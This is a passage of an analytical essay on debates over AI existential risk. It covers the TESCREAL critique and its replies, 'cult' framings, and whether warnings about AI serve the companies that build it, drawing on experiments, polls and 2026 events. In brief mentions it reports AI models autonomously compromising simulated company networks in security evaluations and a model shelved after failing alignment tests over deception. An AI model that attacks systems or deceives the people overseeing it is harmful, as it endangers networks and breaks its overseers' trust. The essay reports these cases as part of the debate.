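Torres's best example compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, whose worldviews Torres calls "identical twins". Torres says Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and does not mind if it replaces humanity. Yudkowsky wants it too, but only after researchers have learned how to give it human values. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their existence. Many people who share Yudkowsky's fear would find that abhorrent, and it shows that he does not object to AI simply because he is attached to the human species.

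Torres attributes the hostility between Yudkowsky and Verdon to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate what divides them. But Yudkowsky thinks the machine Verdon wants to build would kill everyone now alive and leave nothing of value behind. For the people whose lives could be at risk, that disagreement matters much more than any goal the two men share.

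### A shared debate or a shared creed?

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts part of the analysis: Yudkowsky and Andreessen do argue from common assumptions. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their dispute hard to follow.

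Brennan objects that people can share the assumptions of a debate without sharing a creed. A medieval peasant listening to American politicians would correctly notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law, but would learn little from this about how the parties differ on taxes or abortion. Brennan adds that effective altruists often accept the case for worrying about AI but reject transhumanism. Gebru herself similarly said in her conversation with Torres that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist.

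Brennan responds to the charge of religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If that makes a community religious, Brennan is "all for religion".

Torres replies that they never claimed all TESCREALists were the same. In the post for sceptics, they say that a TESCREAList must believe we ought to create a posthuman species, and that some effective altruists do not qualify. This answers Brennan, but it changes the definition Torres gave in 2023, which covered anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. Brennan could point to exceptions when Torres used that definition to claim that TESCREALists share a vision of a posthuman future. The new definition makes the claim true by definition, so the important question becomes how many people in AI qualify. Torres says that nearly everyone in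 Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and one reader of the post guessed that fewer than a fifth of employees at technology companies are, but neither cites a survey.

The philosopher Seth Lazar also rejects the concept. Torres calls him a "TESCREAL denier" and challenges him to explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres thinks is impossible. But a complete history can mention a movement that made little difference to the outcome. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct and that cosmism is nearly identical to longtermism. The Truthdig article also acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits. To show that the ideologies keep the race going today, Torres would need evidence that the companies would slow down without them.

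### What ancestry can show

Galton, the founder of eugenics, also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. Scientists still use both because they can check that the methods work, whatever Galton's opinions were. The claim that advanced AI could kill everyone can also be judged apart from its origins. It may be false, but its descent from eugenics cannot show that it is.

The history of a movement's ideas can show what its members mean by their words. When Bostrom defined existential risk, he included any event that would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential, which for him meant a posthuman future. Someone who promises to reduce existential risk in that sense may be promising to protect a future that most people have never been asked about. This history can also explain why billionaires paid for research on superintelligence. It gives outsiders a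 reason to want other people included when governments decide what to do about superintelligence.

Torres's most serious worry about longtermism is that its arithmetic makes any harm to people alive today look trivial. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, which gives an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected 10³⁰ lives. Torres left the movement partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent, and asks which means could be off limits if the end is paradise.

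Brennan replies that philosophers treat such sums as a paradox to solve and that hardly anybody acts on them. People who reorganise their lives around AI generally think the danger is large and close, so their fear does not depend on counting future people. At Evan Hubinger's odds of more than 10%, the expected death toll within a decade is over 800 million of the eight billion people now alive. Brennan concludes that Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts, since those who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years worry about AI, and those who don't can worry more about the climate. Later in the essay, however, Brennan says that they disagree "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Both disagreements exist, but only the factual one bears on whether AI is dangerous.

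The theory also doesn't easily account for people who came to the fear from outside the bundle. Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" and that neither was Geoffrey Hinton. She thinks Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, who leads an institute concerned with existential risk, and she cited this change as a reason to call the fear a secular religion. She wondered whether scientists adopt it to feel important. Like Andreessen, she treats a scientist who finds the argument convincing as a convert, which leaves open whether the argument is sound.

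Torres's own views are even harder to reconcile with the theory. Brennan quotes an essay in which Torres wrote that, if technology continues to advance at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if." Torres also argued there that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres rejects the posthuman future but still fears that technology will end humanity, so a person can have that fear without sharing the religion.

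### The "cult of AI" in 2026

Nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Maréchal (2026), a policy researcher at Northeastern University, applied the word "cult" to people who want to build superintelligence. Her piece, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, draws on Gebru and Torres, but she is willing to replace their acronym with "the cult of AI" because colleagues told her the acronym put them off. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX went public in June with a pitch that relied heavily on the claim that AGI is near. She argues that he and other billionaires want a world in which most people are superfluous, and that they are using their power to dismantle democratic institutions. In November she discussed the argument in *Engineering Dystopia*, an episode of Let's Talk About Sects, a podcast about cults.

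Andreessen calls people who want governments to stop AI a cult, and he fears that they will succeed. Maréchal applies the word to some of the richest people in the world, who want to build AI as fast as possible and can fund it. Her description fits Andreessen, a billionaire who once publicly called himself a TESCREAList.

Maréchal's target has far more power than his, so its beliefs are more important to examine. But "cult" is no more exact here. She describes rich men with similar ambitions, several of them rivals, not followers controlled by one leader. She also says the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time is rooted in the cult's beliefs. Whether AI is that transformative depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them, and Musk's hopes for posthumanity are not evidence either way.

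A month later, Wallens (2026) argued in *Red Lines* that technology insiders' talk of an AI apocalypse conceals reactionary aims. These insiders range from former employees who call themselves whistleblowers to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Maréchal and Wallens both distrust the industry, but Maréchal had to persuade herself that powerful people "actually believe this stuff", while Wallens suspects that their warnings are a cover.

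## Does public fear of AI serve the companies that build it?

Wallens's suspicion is one form of a common charge, that fear of AI is good for the AI business. The charge contains four claims: fear advertises the product's power, it distracts people from the harm AI already does, it helps big companies get the regulation they want, and the executives who spread it don't believe their own warnings. Critics often make all four claims at once, but each can be true or false regardless of the others. For example, an engineer's sincere fear can still be good publicity, and the danger may be real even if the person warning about it is cynical.

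### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that fear of AI serves as advertising for it. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode about the book, Bender argued that warning people a system will kill them all "is a way of saying it's very powerful". She called doomers and boosters (people who expect AI to solve every problem) "two sides of the same coin". She said both groups think AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about how it will turn out.

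"Inevitable" doesn't describe what everyone she means believes about AI. Yudkowsky wants a treaty against superhuman AI, which would be pointless if nobody could stop its development. The word fits the companies better, since they often justify building AI by saying that somebody else will if they don't.

The argument also depends on how capable the technology is. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give random answers to questions, and wrote that language models cannot reason or understand their own text. If they are right, anyone who spreads hopes or fears about these systems is helping to sell them. But if the systems are powerful, a warning about their power is useful, even when it comes from the company selling them.

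Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, is far more enthusiastic about AI than Bender and Hanna, but he too thinks fear can help sell it. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

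### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first, to repair their systems. The announcement was both a warning and a claim about how good the product was.

The BBC examined this kind of publicity in an article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's objections from the article. She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said companies use them to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

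Outsiders can test AI companies' claims about how powerful their models are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI, found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. In December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

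These results answer the objection that the claims were unsubstantiated, at least for hacking. They do not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended bank. Nor do they rule out a commercial reason for Anthropic to restrict it, since a product that few can buy may seem more desirable. Bender's complaint about workers and the environment would still apply even if every claim about the model were true.

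A later disclosure had a similarly mixed reception. In November, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts thought the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

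### Does fear raise sales or share prices?

Even a true warning could be good for business, but Ng gave no figures to show that it is. One event looks like evidence that warnings help. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for legal limits on AI development, and Anthropic's shares closed up 11.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026).

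The rise after Amodei's essay doesn't show that fear raised the price. The essay also contained a detailed plan for regulation and news of a delay in training the next model, so investors had more than a warning to react to. The shares had been trading for less than a month and were volatile. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that they had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before. By the last close before the essay they had recovered to about $92, a gain of roughly the same size as the one that followed it. A proper test would look at many warnings and compare the share prices of the companies that gave them with those of rivals that did not. Until someone does this, the claim that fear raises valuations rests on a plausible motive.

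*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, offers another explanation for the link between fear and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT caused both, because it attracted money to AI and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But American companies must disclose such risks, and a long list helps protect them if shareholders sue. The founders' letter in the same filing reads more like a sales pitch, because it presents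 avoiding AI's dangers as a large part of why the company exists.

If companies are using fear to win over the public, the campaign is going badly. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, cites another poll in which a majority considered AI bad for society, and reports that lawmakers and White House advisers see the industry's leaders as a political liability. Republican senator John Curtis said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public, and his colleague Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei complaining of his "panic-inducing commentary". Companies could still gain from fear if it impressed investors and corporate customers more than it put off voters.

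Amodei denies that warnings are the main reason people dislike AI. In a reply that Willison (2026) posted in August, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He thought a cheerful marketing campaign would fail but "actually curing cancer" would work. This is a reasonable answer to people who want him to stop warning, but it weakens another defence of the warnings, which is that they hurt his company. If they do little to make the public hostile, they also hurt the company less than they seem to.

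### Attention to present harms

Hanna and Bender argue that talk of extinction leads regulators to neglect wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint in 2023. Their advice, quoted in a philosopher's reply titled *Big bang, low bar*, was to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

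Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating.

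| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

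\* Statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

Frightening headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, in the first study, more worried about immediate harms too. The only result that favours the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

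This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry. But a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same grant money on two problems. Hoes and Gilardi recruited members of the public through a survey website, showed them a few headlines once and measured their opinions, so their results can't show how years of warnings affect laws or research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, doesn't answer those questions either.

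Critics have some evidence from the history of government policy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, recounts how American cigarette executives met in 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, talking up future dangers to make present ones look small. He writes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction. She then praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and some months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

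The sequence may reflect a strategy by the companies, but the release of ChatGPT between the earlier documents and her speech could also have changed officials' minds. EU legislators were still addressing present harms. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing.

### Rules that favour large companies

Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition to explain how fear could produce bad laws. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it was ruining society, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. He says the Baptists of AI sincerely fear catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He expects the Bootleggers to win, as he argues the big banks did after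 the 2008 financial crisis, when a law meant to restrain them left them larger.

Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. This can happen even when the danger is real. Andreessen writes that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", so evidence of capture would be a reason to write the law differently.

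David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. The plan would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen, and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he had objected to an Anthropic draft bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

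He has a point about fixed thresholds, because a training run that only the largest companies can afford today may be within a startup's budget in a few years. Legislators could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Exempting every small model would be riskier, since safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

Parts of Amodei's plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with it. But Anthropic's record gives critics some reason for suspicion. Curi reports that its October bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had generally opposed, and that one of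 its senior policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill.

Sacks expects the companies' warnings to lead to heavy rules that only large companies can afford, while Kayser-Bril expects the same warnings to lead to weak rules that companies write for themselves. So far events fit Kayser-Bril's account better. The leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown Congress had passed no new law. That outcome may be due more to politicians than to the companies' wishes. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

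Governments can also hurt the companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. There is no sign yet that the warnings have won either company a regulatory advantage in Washington.

### Do the people who warn believe it?

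Andreessen doubts the sincerity of people who build AI and also warn about it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who helped create the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, a developer who warns that his work may end the world is boasting about its importance. Andreessen advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

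In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they must stop building the technology and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich shareholders.

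Ford could prevent its own trucks from catching fire, but one AI company cannot prevent a catastrophe by closing if its rivals carry on. Amodei argues that a careful company can push the others to be more careful, and that stopping would leave AI development to authoritarian states. This reasoning conveniently allows Anthropic to keep selling Claude, and it may be wrong. But people can sincerely believe a bad justification, or keep doing profitable things they know are dangerous, so Newport's argument is a better case against the companies' ethics than against their sincerity.

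The charge of insincerity is even weaker against people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 before he began to warn in public. Andreessen answers that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" by universities, think tanks and activist groups. Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported both benefits and risks. Ng more plausibly argues that people who get praise for mild warnings then feel pressure to make stronger ones.

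Surveys include researchers who have never sought public attention. In one published in 2018, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues found the same median when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The earlier survey came out four years before ChatGPT, so its respondents were not trying to promote a chatbot. Its result shows that the worry was common in the field, though the typical researcher thought catastrophe unlikely.

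Some people who earn their living from AI want governments to be able to slow its development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than signatures. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but customers don't want a deceptive model either, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei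 recommends for the whole industry.

Meanwhile, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

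Lifland and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström both support a pause, and neither sells an AI product. Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Both men find the company's response inadequate because they think the danger is at least as great as Amodei says.
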